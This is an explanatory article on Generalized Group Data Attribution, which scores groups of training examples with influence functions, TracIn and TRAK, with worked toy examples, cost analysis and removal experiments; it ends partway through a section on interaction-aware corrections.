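# Generalized Group Data Attribution: the work of Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues on tracing model behavior to groups of training data

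## Tracing a model's behavior to its training data

Generalized Group Data Attribution, or GGDA, is a framework for estimating how much different parts of a training set contributed to a machine learning model's behavior. Methods for this task, known as data attribution, usually score every training example separately. GGDA divides the training set into non-overlapping groups and gives each group one score, which takes much less computation. Dan Ley, Suraj Srinivas, Shichang Zhang, Gili Rusak and Himabindu Lakkaraju, all at Harvard at the time, introduced it in October 2024 in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*. They report that grouping speeds up several existing methods by as much as 10 to 50 times, with some loss of fidelity. Fidelity is how closely the scores match the effect of removing the data and retraining the model.

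Lakkaraju and colleagues posted *Generalized Group Data Attribution* on the preprint server arXiv, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has a 2024 listing for it. The listing probably belongs to a workshop, *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, which Elisa Nguyen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues held on December 14, 2024. The evidence is circumstantial. The paper's subject fits the workshop, and its listing number is close to that of Wei, Padhi and colleagues' *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, which was a poster there.

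*Generalized Group Data Attribution* seems not to have appeared in a journal or as a full conference paper by mid-2026. Zhang's CV of late 2025 lists it as under review at *Management Science*, with Ley and Zhang as equal contributors, and the mid-2026 version still lists it as under review. Lakkaraju includes it among her selected preprints. ML Anthology's page for Lakkaraju, which indexes 71 publications, does not include it.

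### The leave-one-out question

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until its errors on the training examples are small. A loss function measures the error on one example, and the training loss is the average over all n examples. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the parameters would have to change for the loss to increase fastest, and the rate of that increase. The training procedure repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the training loss. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel out, so their average is zero even though each one is usually not.

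How far the parameters would move without one training example's pull depends on how the training loss curves around its minimum. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Removing a pull of a given strength shifts the minimum only slightly where the loss curves steeply, and much more where it is nearly flat.

The question behind data attribution is what the model would have done if a given example had been absent from training. The literal way to answer it is to take the example out, train again and compare. Write θ for the parameters after training on everything, θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training on everything except example i, and g for a property function, which is any single number that one can compute from a model's parameters, such as its loss on one test example or on a whole test set. The leave-one-out score of example i is then

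LOO(i) = g(θ₋ᵢ) − g(θ)

If g is a test loss, a positive score means that the model does worse without the example, so the example was helping. (Sign conventions vary. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, score the effect of giving an example more weight, so their positive scores mark harmful examples.)

For example, suppose a model is a single number used to predict each of 100 data points, and the loss for each point is half the squared distance between the point and that number. The number with the lowest training loss is the average of the points. If the average is 10 and one of the points is 109, the average of the other 99 is 9. Removing that point changes the model from 10 to 9, so if g is the number itself, the point's leave-one-out score is −1.

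Scoring every example this way takes n + 1 trainings, one on the full set and one for each omission. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, that is 60,001 trainings of a model that is tiny by current standards. Even more are needed because training is partly random. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Ley, Zhang and Lakkaraju, lists the sources of this randomness: the starting values of the parameters, the sampling of batches, noise that some training methods add on purpose, and the rounding of numbers in the computer. Two models trained on identical data will therefore differ somewhat, so an experimenter has to repeat the trainings and average the results to isolate the effect of one missing example.

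### Three ways around retraining

Influence functions use calculus to estimate the effect of deleting an example without training the model a second time. They come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates how fast the loss-minimizing parameters would move if the example's loss were given slightly more weight. This rate depends only on the example's gradient and the Hessian, both of which one can compute from the already trained model. Deleting the example changes its weight by −1/n, so one multiplies the rate by −1/n to estimate the shift in parameters, assuming the rate stays constant, and then uses the gradient of g to convert that into a shift in the property. In the toy case, the outlier's gradient has size 99 (its distance from the average) and the curvature is 1, so the estimated change is −99/100,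 or −0.99, against a true value of −1.

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, tracks the training process and does not use the Hessian. A training step on one example also changes the loss on others. If the gradient of a training example points the same way as the gradient of a test example, a step that lowers the loss on the first also lowers it on the second. TracIn measures this alignment at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results. A training example that repeatedly pushed the model toward the right answer on the test example gets a high score.

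TRAK, introduced by Sung Min Park and colleagues in 2023, trains only a handful of models, each on a random part of the data. For each model, it compresses the gradients by random projection, which turns a list of millions of numbers into a short list while roughly preserving how well any two gradients align. It then computes something close to an influence function on the short lists, with a small, easily inverted matrix in place of the Hessian. For this reason, Deng and colleagues class TRAK as a variant of the influence function. TRAK then combines the scores across models, which smooths out some of the randomness of training.

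### The case against scoring single points

All three methods avoid n + 1 trainings, but they still need a separate gradient for every training example. "Generalized Group Data Attribution" criticizes individual attribution partly for this reason, since the computation grows with the number of training points. The paper also argues that one point among billions may have no measurable effect on the model, and that scores for single predictions miss properties of the whole model, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness.

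The complaint that attribution takes a lot of computation is sound. The procedure Zhu and Cangelosi describe starts with a heavy calculation for the test example, using the Hessian or a substitute for it. It then takes the product of the result with the gradient of every example in the training set. Grouping shortens this second step, but so do other methods. In their survey, Deng and colleagues describe methods that first pick out the training examples most similar to the test example, by their internal representations or simply by shared words, and score only those. They discuss GGDA alongside these methods, and add that none of them addresses what they regard as the main bottleneck, the calculation with the inverse Hessian.

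The complaint about overall properties is a fair description of common practice, but it has little to do with groups, because the choice of what to measure is separate from the choice of how to divide the training data. An influence function for the loss on a whole test set uses the average test gradient instead of the gradient for one test example, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Accuracy is harder to handle because it counts correct answers and so changes in jumps. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero. Many measures of fairness have the same problem, since they compare rates of correct or favorable decisions. Someone has to choose a smooth substitute, typically the loss, whether the scores are assigned to groups or to individual training examples.

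There is now good evidence, at least for image generators, for the claim that a single training point may have no measurable effect. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes experiments by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who built generators out of many small components, each trained on a different slice of the data. To see what a generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off the components trained on it. They trained 24 of these ensembles on sets ranging from 256 images to more than 160,000, and for each generated picture they measured the largest change that removing any one piece of training data could cause. The change shrank as the training sets grew, following an inverse power law. The same pattern appeared in a small-scale test where they trained 1,282 separate models instead of switching off components. An earlier preprint on the same approach, *Ablation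 Based Counterfactuals* (2024), reported that some generated images could not be attributed to any single source of training data.

These results also raise doubts about the proposed remedy of attributing behavior to groups. Dai and Gifford removed a constant fraction of the data, so the removed part grew with the training set, yet the effect still shrank. They report that, at large scale, one can often remove every image by a given artist without changing the generated picture. Removing a group can therefore have an effect as hard to detect as that of removing a single point. It is unclear how far this applies to GGDA, because Lakkaraju and colleagues tested classifiers and measured accuracy across a test set, where a removal could matter on average without changing any particular output much. Dai and Gifford's work also doesn't establish whether language models behave the same way.

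Redundancy probably explains part of the pattern, and it suggests a better argument for groups than dilution does. Suppose a training set holds two nearly identical photographs. Removing either one changes the model very little because the other remains, but removing both may change it a lot. Testing the photographs one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. A group score could capture their joint effect, but only if both photographs are in the same group and the method can detect effects that members have together but not separately.

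The complaint is a serious one against leave-one-out by retraining, but it is too broad when applied to influence functions, and it does not establish that individual scores are meaningless. Leave-one-out compares two trained models, so the effect of the missing example has to stand out against the random differences between training runs. In the toy case with a million data points instead of a hundred, and the same average of 10, dropping the outlier moves the guess by about 0.0001. In a real network, a shift of that size would be too small to distinguish from those random differences. The influence function, however, needs only one trained model. The outlier's pull on the guess is still 99, and only the factor 1/n, which converts the pull into a removal effect, has shrunk. That factor is the same for every point, so it does not affect their ranking.

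Even when the derivative exists, it may not be informative. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, with upward curvature in every direction, and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. In practice, researchers add a damping term, a small constant that makes the Hessian invertible, or replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix. Deng and colleagues cite 2022 work by Juhan Bae and others, which found that influence functions in deep networks do not closely track the results of leave-one-out retraining, but instead track the effect of removing the example while keeping the model's predictions near their old values. The survey also notes that influence functions tend to rank examples as unimportant when the model already predicts them confidently. Training noise remains a problem too, because a different random start gives a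 different model with different derivatives, and this variation can obscure the signal unless researchers average over several models.

One response is to stop using retraining as the standard of comparison. For cases where an investigator has only the finished model, Wei and colleagues propose training it a little further, with suitable adjustment and averaging, to measure how sensitive it is to each example. By this standard, simple methods that use only gradients can perform well at first but get worse as the further training continues. Influence functions are steadier, though their approximations were surprisingly poor. Measuring an existing model's sensitivity is narrower than determining what a model trained without the example would have been like, but it may be more useful for someone debugging a particular model.

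Another reason not to dismiss a derivative when the corresponding removal is too small to measure is that many small derivatives can add up to an effect large enough to test. With influence functions, a group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores, so grouping cannot reveal a joint effect that the individual scores miss, such as the one in the case of the two photographs. Grouping does provide the sum with less computation, and it makes the removal large enough to check by retraining.

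## How group scores are computed and why they are cheaper

GGDA splits the training set into k groups, which may differ in size, and estimates how much each group Z influences a property function g. The literal way to measure that influence is to remove the whole group, train again and compare:

LGO(Z) = g(θ₋Z) − g(θ)

Here θ₋Z is the parameters after training on everything outside Z. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* has the subtraction in the other order, but the order here matches the leave-one-out score above. Because training is partly random, the formal definition averages each term over repeated runs. Without those repeats, scoring every group this way takes k + 1 training runs. For MNIST in groups of 64, that is 939 runs instead of 60,001, which is still far too many for most purposes.

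Individual attribution is a special case of group attribution. If every group holds one example and g is the loss on one test example, the leave-group-out score is the leave-one-out score for that test example. Lakkaraju and colleagues require every group method to reduce to the existing individual method in this way. They also require its computation to grow with the number of groups, not the number of examples. This rules out scoring each example and adding up the scores, as Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) did in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*.

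### The group influence formula

The derivation starts by giving the group a little extra weight in the training loss. Write L for the average training loss, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, and ε for the extra weight:

L_ε(θ) = L(θ) + (ε/n) × (sum of ℓᵢ(θ) over the examples i in Z)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original training loss, and setting it to −1 deletes the group. Let θ minimize the original loss and θ + Δ minimize the reweighted loss. The aim is to find Δ.

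At the new minimum, the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero. One can approximate that gradient by starting from its value at θ and adding the Hessian times the step Δ. The gradient of L at θ is already zero, so only the group's part remains. Write G(Z) for the sum of the members' gradients at θ, H for the Hessian of L, and H(Z) for the sum of the members' own Hessians:

(ε/n) G(Z) + [H + (ε/n) H(Z)] Δ ≈ 0

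For small ε, Δ is itself roughly proportional to ε, so the term (ε/n) H(Z) Δ is of order ε². The derivation drops it and solves for the shift:

Δ ≈ −(ε/n) H⁻¹ G(Z)

The gradient of g converts this shift in parameters into a shift in the property. With ε = −1 for removal, the result is

g(θ₋Z) − g(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇g · H⁻¹ G(Z)

If Z holds one example and g is a single test loss, this is the ordinary influence function. The formula is linear in the gradients, so a group's score is the sum of its members' individual scores.

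Lakkaraju and colleagues list four assumptions. The original parameters minimize the original loss, the new parameters minimize the reweighted loss, the Hessian at θ exists and is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction), and the reweighted loss is "locally linear" between the two minima. The last assumption can't be right as worded, because a linear loss has no curvature and its Hessian would be zero. The derivation needs the gradient to change linearly, so the loss has to be roughly quadratic.

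Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, give a more careful version of the argument. They assume continuous second derivatives near θ, and a zero gradient and positive definite Hessian at θ. They then use the implicit function theorem to show that the minimum moves smoothly as the weight changes. As the weight approaches zero, the error shrinks faster than the weight does. But removing data changes the weight by a fixed amount, and they note that the argument does not guarantee accuracy for a change of that size. This matters more for groups than for single examples, because deleting a group changes the weight of all its members at once.

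### An example with four numbers

The toy model again fits a single number to data, here 1, 2, 3 and 6. The fit is their average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. Each point's gradient is the fit minus the point, so the gradients are 2, 1, 0 and −3, which add up to zero as they should at a minimum. The quantity g is the fitted number itself.

For the group {1, 2}, the gradients sum to 3, and the estimated effect of removal is 3/4, or 0.75. The separate estimates for the two points, 0.5 and 0.25, add up to the same 0.75. Refitting to the remaining points, 3 and 6, gives 4.5, so the true shift is 1.5, twice the estimate.

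The missing half comes from the dropped term. With that term kept and ε = −1, the equation becomes (1 − 2/4) Δ = 3/4, so Δ is 1.5. Removing half of the data removes half of the curvature, but the influence function still uses the curvature of the full dataset. Keeping the term is equivalent to taking one step of Newton's method on the loss without the group. Koh and colleagues show that this step is exact for quadratic losses like this one. However, it needs a new Hessian inverse for every group, and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) say in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that people rarely use it at scale for that reason.

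The same two researchers propose a compromise in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025). They take a separate Newton step for each single example and add the results, which in many models requires only a cheap correction to each influence score. On the four numbers this recovers part of the gap:

| Removed | Influence function | Sum of one-point Newton steps | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
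| {2} | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| {1, 2} | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The compromise works best when the gradients and curvature of different examples point in nearly perpendicular directions, as they often do in models with many parameters. In a model with one parameter, all examples share the same direction. The last column also shows that the true effects don't add up, since the individual effects of 0.67 and 0.33 sum to 1, but the group's effect is 1.5. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

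In the toy model, removing m of n points makes the estimate too small by a factor of 1 − m/n, so the shortfall is about 0.1 percent for 64 points out of 60,000. The shortfall can be larger in a large network, because a handful of examples may supply nearly all the curvature in some direction. Koh and colleagues analyze a linear classifier and a group made up of copies of one example, and show that the shortfall is largest when few of the remaining examples lie in the same direction as the removed ones. The estimate is therefore less accurate for a group of similar, unusual examples than the group's size would suggest.

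The formula also uses a straight-line approximation from the parameters to the property. This adds no error in the example so far, because g is the fitted number. Now suppose g is the loss on a test point at 4. Removing {1, 2} moves the fit from 3 to 4.5, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of −0.375. The influence estimate is −0.75, twice the actual change, even though it uses a shift that is too small. It overshoots because it ignores how the test loss flattens as the fit approaches 4 and rises once the fit passes it.

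### Where the saving comes from

The Hessian calculation produces a vector v = H⁻¹∇g, which has one entry for each model parameter. Each score is the inner product of v with a training gradient, and GGDA speeds up only the work on those gradients.

Generalized Group Data Attribution can calculate one gradient per group because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Software can add up the losses of all the examples in a group and differentiate the total once. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that this batched gradient takes about as long to compute as the gradient of one example, so for n training examples in k groups, k gradient calculations replace n.

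Making groups larger stops speeding up the computation once they exceed b, the largest batch size the hardware can handle. A group larger than b needs several batches, and covering all n training examples always takes at least n/b batches. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore suggest using at least about n/b groups. If b were 512 on MNIST, groups of 64 would take 938 gradient calculations and groups of 512 would take 118. Groups of 1,024 would need two batches each and would again take about 118 calculations, so the scores would be coarser but no faster to compute.

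Grouping reduces time and memory more than it reduces arithmetic, because the network still has to process every example. Much of the saving is in memory. ResNet-18, an image classifier in the GGDA experiments, has about 11 million parameters. At four bytes per number, storing 512 separate gradients takes roughly 23 gigabytes, while storing their sum takes 45 megabytes.

For a single property function, though, one can compute all the individual scores without forming the individual gradients. The inner product of v with an example's gradient is the rate at which that example's loss changes as the parameters move along v. Forward-mode differentiation, which current machine learning software supports, computes this rate for every example in a batch in one pass. All n scores then take about n/b passes, the same number as grouping needs in the best case. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare their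 method with n independent forward and backward passes, so the speedups may overstate its advantage over the best way of computing individual scores. Individual scores are also more flexible because they can be added to estimate the influence of any subset of the data, whereas group scores cover only whole groups and combinations of them.

Calculating v takes as long with groups as without. Koh and Liang explain in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) that forming and inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is impractical for a large network. They instead approximate v iteratively, multiplying the Hessian by one vector at a time, which software can do without writing out the matrix. LiSSA, one such procedure, takes 4,000 of these multiplications per property function with the settings in the GGDA experiments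 (20 repeats of 200 steps), however many groups there are. This is why grouping made the LiSSA version less than twice as fast on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, but made TracIn more than 20 times as fast.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, an algorithm for the Hessian step itself. An investigator could in principle combine such a method with grouping, since the two speed up different parts of the calculation.

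### Group versions of TracIn and TRAK

TracIn avoids the inverse Hessian, which Pruthi and colleagues describe in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) as costly and complex to compute for large models. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat TracIn as an influence function with the identity matrix in place of H⁻¹, while acknowledging that this was not its original motivation. The group version is then

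TracIn(Z) = sum over checkpoints of ∇g · G(Z)

with both gradients taken at the checkpoint in question. In the GGDA experiments there is only one checkpoint, the final model, so the score is a single inner product. Like the group influence function, it equals the sum of the individual scores exactly.

In the four-number example, the Hessian is 1, so the substitution changes nothing. In a real network, it amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions. The 2024 paper *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* calls this approximation "naive yet aggressive". The approximation is attractive for group attribution because almost all the remaining work is computing gradients, which grouping speeds up.

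In the reading of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the matrix that TRAK uses in place of the Hessian is the empirical Fisher matrix, F, which one builds by taking the outer product of each training gradient with itself and adding up the results. For a model with two parameters, a gradient (a, b) contributes the entries a², ab, ab and b². Group TRAK is then

TRAK(Z) = sum over trained models of ∇g · F⁻¹ G(Z)

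with compressed gradients throughout. Grouping does nothing to reduce the training of those models, of which the GGDA experiments use ten.

The original TRAK matrix differs slightly in using gradients of the model's output f instead of the loss. The argument for treating the two matrices as equivalent uses a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and the loss log(1 + exp(−y f/T)), where T is a temperature that scales the model's confidence. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of f times a number that depends on how wrong the model is about that example. The outer product squares this number, and the result is the example's weight in the matrix. At T = 1, an example whose correct label has a predicted probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one at 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0001. As T grows, the predictions all approach 0.5 and the weight approaches 1/(4T²)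 for every example, so the two matrices become proportional.

That is valid as a limit. But the score also contains the loss gradients of the training examples, and a high temperature would even those out as well, so recovering TRAK requires raising the temperature in the matrix but not in G(Z). At ordinary temperatures the two matrices can differ greatly. The empirical Fisher matrix also differs from the Hessian, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge. For the four numbers, the squared gradients sum to 14, while the second derivatives sum to 4.

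Grouping then adds an approximation of its own. Building F requires a separate gradient for each example, which GGDA is meant to avoid, so Lakkaraju and colleagues substitute a batched Fisher matrix:

F_batched = sum over groups of G(Z) G(Z)ᵀ

Summing the gradients within each group changes the estimate of F. If a group holds two examples with opposite gradients u and −u, they contribute 2uuᵀ to F but nothing to the batched matrix, because their sum is zero. If a group holds m examples with the same gradient u, they contribute m uuᵀ to F and m² uuᵀ to the batched matrix, which overcounts them by a factor of m. For the four numbers, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 6 gives 3² + (−3)² = 18, and pairing 1 with 6 and 2 with 3 gives (−1)² + 1² = 2, while the correct value is 14. A group's score from the batched matrix is therefore no longer the sum of its members' individual scores.

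Lakkaraju and colleagues expect a small error when the gradients within each group are aligned, which holds for the directions but not for the scale. If all groups were the same size and perfectly aligned, the overcounting would shrink every score by the same factor without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when some groups are larger or better aligned than others. Dividing each group's outer product by the group's size would make the aligned case exact, and the remaining error would come from the spread of gradients within groups. If groups are chosen randomly from a large training set and the training loss is at its minimum, the positive and negative cross terms roughly cancel on average. The batched matrix then has about the right scale, but it is noisy when there are few groups.

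Very large groups can also make the batched matrix impossible to invert without a damping term. The matrix is a sum of one outer product per group, so its rank is at most the number of groups. With groups of 1,024, the largest size in the GGDA experiments, CIFAR-10 has about 49 groups, but its compressed gradients have 64 dimensions.

### Reusing Hessian solutions for any subset

One Hessian calculation per property function is a modest amount of computation when there is only one property, but the total grows when the property changes with the data removed. In cross-validation, for instance, one leaves out part of the training set and measures the loss on that same part. Koh and colleagues point out that influence is not additive for this kind of loss and must be calculated separately for every subset. Andrea Schioppa and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*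 (2021), where the full iterative procedure must be rerun for each example whose influence one wants to know.

Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, use groups to reduce this cost. They cluster the training examples by gradient, average the gradients in each cluster, and multiply each average by the inverse of a damped substitute for the Hessian. They store the results. To estimate the effect of removing a subset S, they count how many members of S fall in each cluster and add up the stored results in those proportions:

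H⁻¹ G(S) ≈ sum over clusters c of (number of members of S in c) × (stored result for c)

The subset can contain any points from any clusters, whereas a GGDA score applies to a whole group. *Clustered Influence Functions* reports that each query takes milliseconds after the initial computation.

This flexibility introduces an error because the method treats every member of a cluster as if it had the cluster's average gradient. Suppose the four numbers form the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {6}, with average gradients of 1 and −3. The estimate for removing {1, 2} is 2/4, or 0.5, instead of the 0.75 that the influence formula gives. If {1, 2} is its own cluster, that estimate is 0.75, but the estimate for removing 1 alone is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

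Badó and Fenech bound the total error by two terms: the scatter of gradients within clusters, which falls as the number of clusters rises, and the numerical error in the stored solutions, which falls as the solver runs longer. A user can therefore use the bound to decide whether to add clusters or run the solver longer.

They measured the speed on 150 subset queries for CIFAR-10. The time fell from 32.1 hours to 2.1 for LeNet, a small network, from 63.3 to 5.4 for AlexNet, and from 75.0 to 5.4 for ResNet-18. The rank correlations, apparently with the scores from solving each query separately, were 0.94, 0.99 and 0.75. Using 50 clusters raised the ResNet-18 correlation to 0.94, but more clusters take longer. If the solutions take up nearly all the time, a 14-fold speedup on 150 queries corresponds to about 11 clusters, and 50 clusters would make the method only about three times as fast as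 solving each query separately. The bound measures the distance to the influence formula, not to retraining, so even with a perfect cache the method would still estimate 0.75 for removing {1, 2}.

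## Do group scores predict what happens when data are removed?

Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the highest-scoring part of the training set, retrained the model, and measured how far test accuracy fell. A larger fall counts as a better result, because it means accuracy depended more on the high-scoring data. This test is looser than comparing each group's score with its leave-group-out effect, which they did not do. They mainly wanted to know whether group scores would do about as well as individual scores.

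### The 2024 removal experiment

The experiment covered four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Predict whether a borrower will default on a home equity credit line | 7,896 | Logistic regression and two small neural networks |
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | 60,000 | Network with three hidden layers of 150 units |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort small color photographs into ten classes | 50,000 | ResNet-18 |
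| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 50,000 | BERT, a pretrained language model |

Lakkaraju and colleagues trained each model on the full training set, divided the set into groups and scored the groups with TracIn, TRAK and two influence functions, one using LiSSA for the Hessian step and one replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix. Group sizes started at 1, which is individual attribution, and doubled up to 1,024. They then removed the top groups one after another until 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training points were gone. If they needed only part of the last group, they picked points from it at random.

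Lakkaraju and colleagues compared four ways of forming groups. The simplest assigns points at random. The other three use k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. K-Means grouping clusters the raw inputs, Repr-K-Means clusters the network's internal representations of those inputs, and Grad-K-Means clusters the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations in the layer before the classifier.

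For a standard classifier, that last gradient equals Wᵀ(p − y), where W is the weight matrix of the final layer, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Two images with the same label and the same predictions have the same gradient, even if they look different. Grad-K-Means therefore groups training points by the model's error on them.

Grad-K-Means gave the best results on every dataset. On MNIST, removing the top 20 percent of training data by its group scores lowered accuracy about as much as removing the top 20 percent by individual scores. On CIFAR-10, *Generalized Group Data Attribution* describes performance as "roughly equivalent" for group sizes 1, 4, 16 and 64. The accuracies appear only in graphs, so it is hard to say how much fidelity grouping lost.

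Random grouping did worse because it mixed helpful and harmful points. The top random groups of 64 contained roughly equal numbers of points with positive and negative individual scores, while the top Grad-K-Means group of 64 contained only positive ones. Averaging explains most of this. At a minimum of the training loss, influence scores average zero over the training set. If their standard deviation is s, the average score in a random group of 64 has a standard deviation of s/8. Even a group two standard deviations above the mean averages s/4 per point, so removing it is not very different from removing 64 points at random.

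The test is less informative for the largest groups. One percent of MNIST is 600 images, fewer than one group of 1,024, so the removed points are a random part of a single group. On HELOC, even 20 percent is about one and a half groups of that size. K-means clusters also vary in size, and the formula adds up the members' gradients. A large cluster of points with little influence can therefore outrank a small cluster of influential ones, although removing the small cluster would harm the model more per point.

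### How much time grouping saved

Lakkaraju and colleagues give detailed timings for their experiment on mislabeled data, which used the same datasets and methods. The table shows the time in seconds for individual scores, then for Grad-K-Means groups of 256. The HELOC figures are for the smaller neural network.

| Method | HELOC | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 10.6 → 0.28 | 208 → 5.69 | 558 → 24.1 | 1,743 → 119 |
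| Influence function (Fisher) | 9.25 → 0.23 | 287 → 4.58 | 497 → 35.0 | 2,207 → 135 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 18.5 → 9.65 | 220 → 23.2 | 835 → 447 | 2,043 → 392 |
| TRAK | 46.4 → 0.77 | 868 → 33.0 | 1,814 → 188 | 4,947 → 788 |

On CIFAR-10, grouping sped up LiSSA far less than it sped up the other methods because it does not change the Hessian calculation. LiSSA took 452 seconds with groups of 64 and 447 seconds with groups of 256, so nearly all of the remaining time went to that calculation. On MNIST, where the network is much smaller, the Hessian calculation took about 20 seconds, and grouping made LiSSA more than nine times as fast.

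Larger groups also gave TracIn only a limited speedup. On CIFAR-10, going from groups of 64 to groups of 256 cut the number of groups by three quarters but the time by only one quarter, from 31.6 to 24.1 seconds. In a separate pruning experiment with groups of 1,024, TracIn took 35.2 seconds. Groups of this size probably exceeded the hardware's batch limit.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* does not state whether the timings include clustering. They probably don't, since TracIn with groups of 256 took only 0.08 seconds for logistic regression on HELOC. Including it would probably not change the overall results much. Grad-K-Means needs one forward pass over the training set to get predictions, then runs k-means. For CIFAR-10 in groups of 256, each k-means step compares 50,000 points with about 195 centers, and the experiment allowed at most 60 steps. A modern GPU can do that in seconds.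 The same clustering can also be reused for several attribution methods and property functions. But where the grouped run takes only 5 or 6 seconds, as on MNIST, a few extra seconds would noticeably reduce the speedup.

### A weak standard of comparison

Group scores that match individual scores are only impressive if the individual scores are good, and the experiment used reduced versions of several methods. For TracIn, Lakkaraju and colleagues used only the final model. A network that fits its training data well has tiny gradients for most examples by the end of training, so scores from the final model leave out much of what those examples contributed earlier.

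For TRAK and the Fisher influence function, Lakkaraju and colleagues compressed each gradient to 16 numbers on HELOC, 32 on MNIST and QNLI, and 64 on CIFAR-10. Random projection to d numbers typically changes the cosine between two gradients by about 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 numbers and 0.125 for 64. Errors this large can hide a weak alignment. Heo and colleagues used 2,048 numbers for TRAK, which gives an error of about 0.02, and ten checkpoints for TracIn. If the individual scores are mostly noise, pooling them into groups loses little, so the experiment may understate how much fidelity grouping would lose with better scores.

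The removal test also covers only the top of the ranking, so it does not show whether the rest of the ranking is right or whether a group with twice the score of another has twice the effect. Researchers have tested this for summed influence scores, which equal GGDA's group scores for TracIn and for the influence function with the ordinary Hessian.

### Good rankings, wrong magnitudes

Koh and colleagues tested summed influence on logistic regression with five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups of similar points, including points that shared a feature value, had similar inputs according to clustering, or had similar gradients according to clustering. Clustering by gradients is similar to Grad-K-Means, but it uses gradients with respect to the model's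 parameters.

The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups very similarly, with a Spearman correlation between 0.89 and 0.99. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The predicted sizes of the effects were often badly wrong, and usually too small. However, they could be too large for groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test point, as in the four-number example.

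Estimates with large errors can still rank groups correctly if they are too small by a similar factor for every group. Koh and colleagues could not prove that the factor should be similar. For a group made of copies of one point, their theory allows it to vary widely when regularization (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) is weak. They also constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and a more accurate Newton estimate have opposite signs. On real data, however, the groups lay close to a single curve relating estimated effects to actual ones. The result also held for groups that arise naturally. When they grouped the examples in a dataset of sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, the correlation between estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

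Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question. Basu, You and Feizi tested a neural network in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019). Their correction for large groups changes the influence formula in two ways. First, it divides the estimate by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the data removed, because the remaining points then carry more weight. (In the four-number example, this alone turns the estimate of 0.75 for removing {1, 2} into the correct 1.5.) Second, it adds a term that depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole dataset.

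The correction worked for logistic regression. On MNIST, it raised the correlation with retraining by more than 40 percent in almost every case where the removed group held more than 36 percent of the data. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15 percent at every size. But for a neural network with two hidden layers, both the original and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with retraining. The result is narrow, because Basu and colleagues looked mainly at a single misclassified test point, but it is still a reason for caution about GGDA, which Lakkaraju and colleagues intended mainly for nonlinear models.

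### Groups of similar points

Heo and colleagues ran a broader test on groups they expected to be difficult. They used six combinations of data and model: logistic regression on MNIST, small neural networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and two regression datasets, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They formed each group by picking a training point at random and adding its nearest neighbors, measured by the model's output. Groups had 400 points, or 100 for one small dataset. For each of 50 groups per combination, they retrained from scratch and measured the change in average test loss.

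The Spearman correlation between summed influence scores and retraining results ranged from strong on MNIST to nearly zero on the harder combinations. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about equally well. The second-order correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable.

Heo and colleagues improved the estimate by replacing the straight-line conversion from parameters to property with one that includes the curvature of g, written H_g:

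effect of removing Z ≈ ∇g · δ + ½ δᵀ H_g δ, with δ = (1/n) H⁻¹ G(Z)

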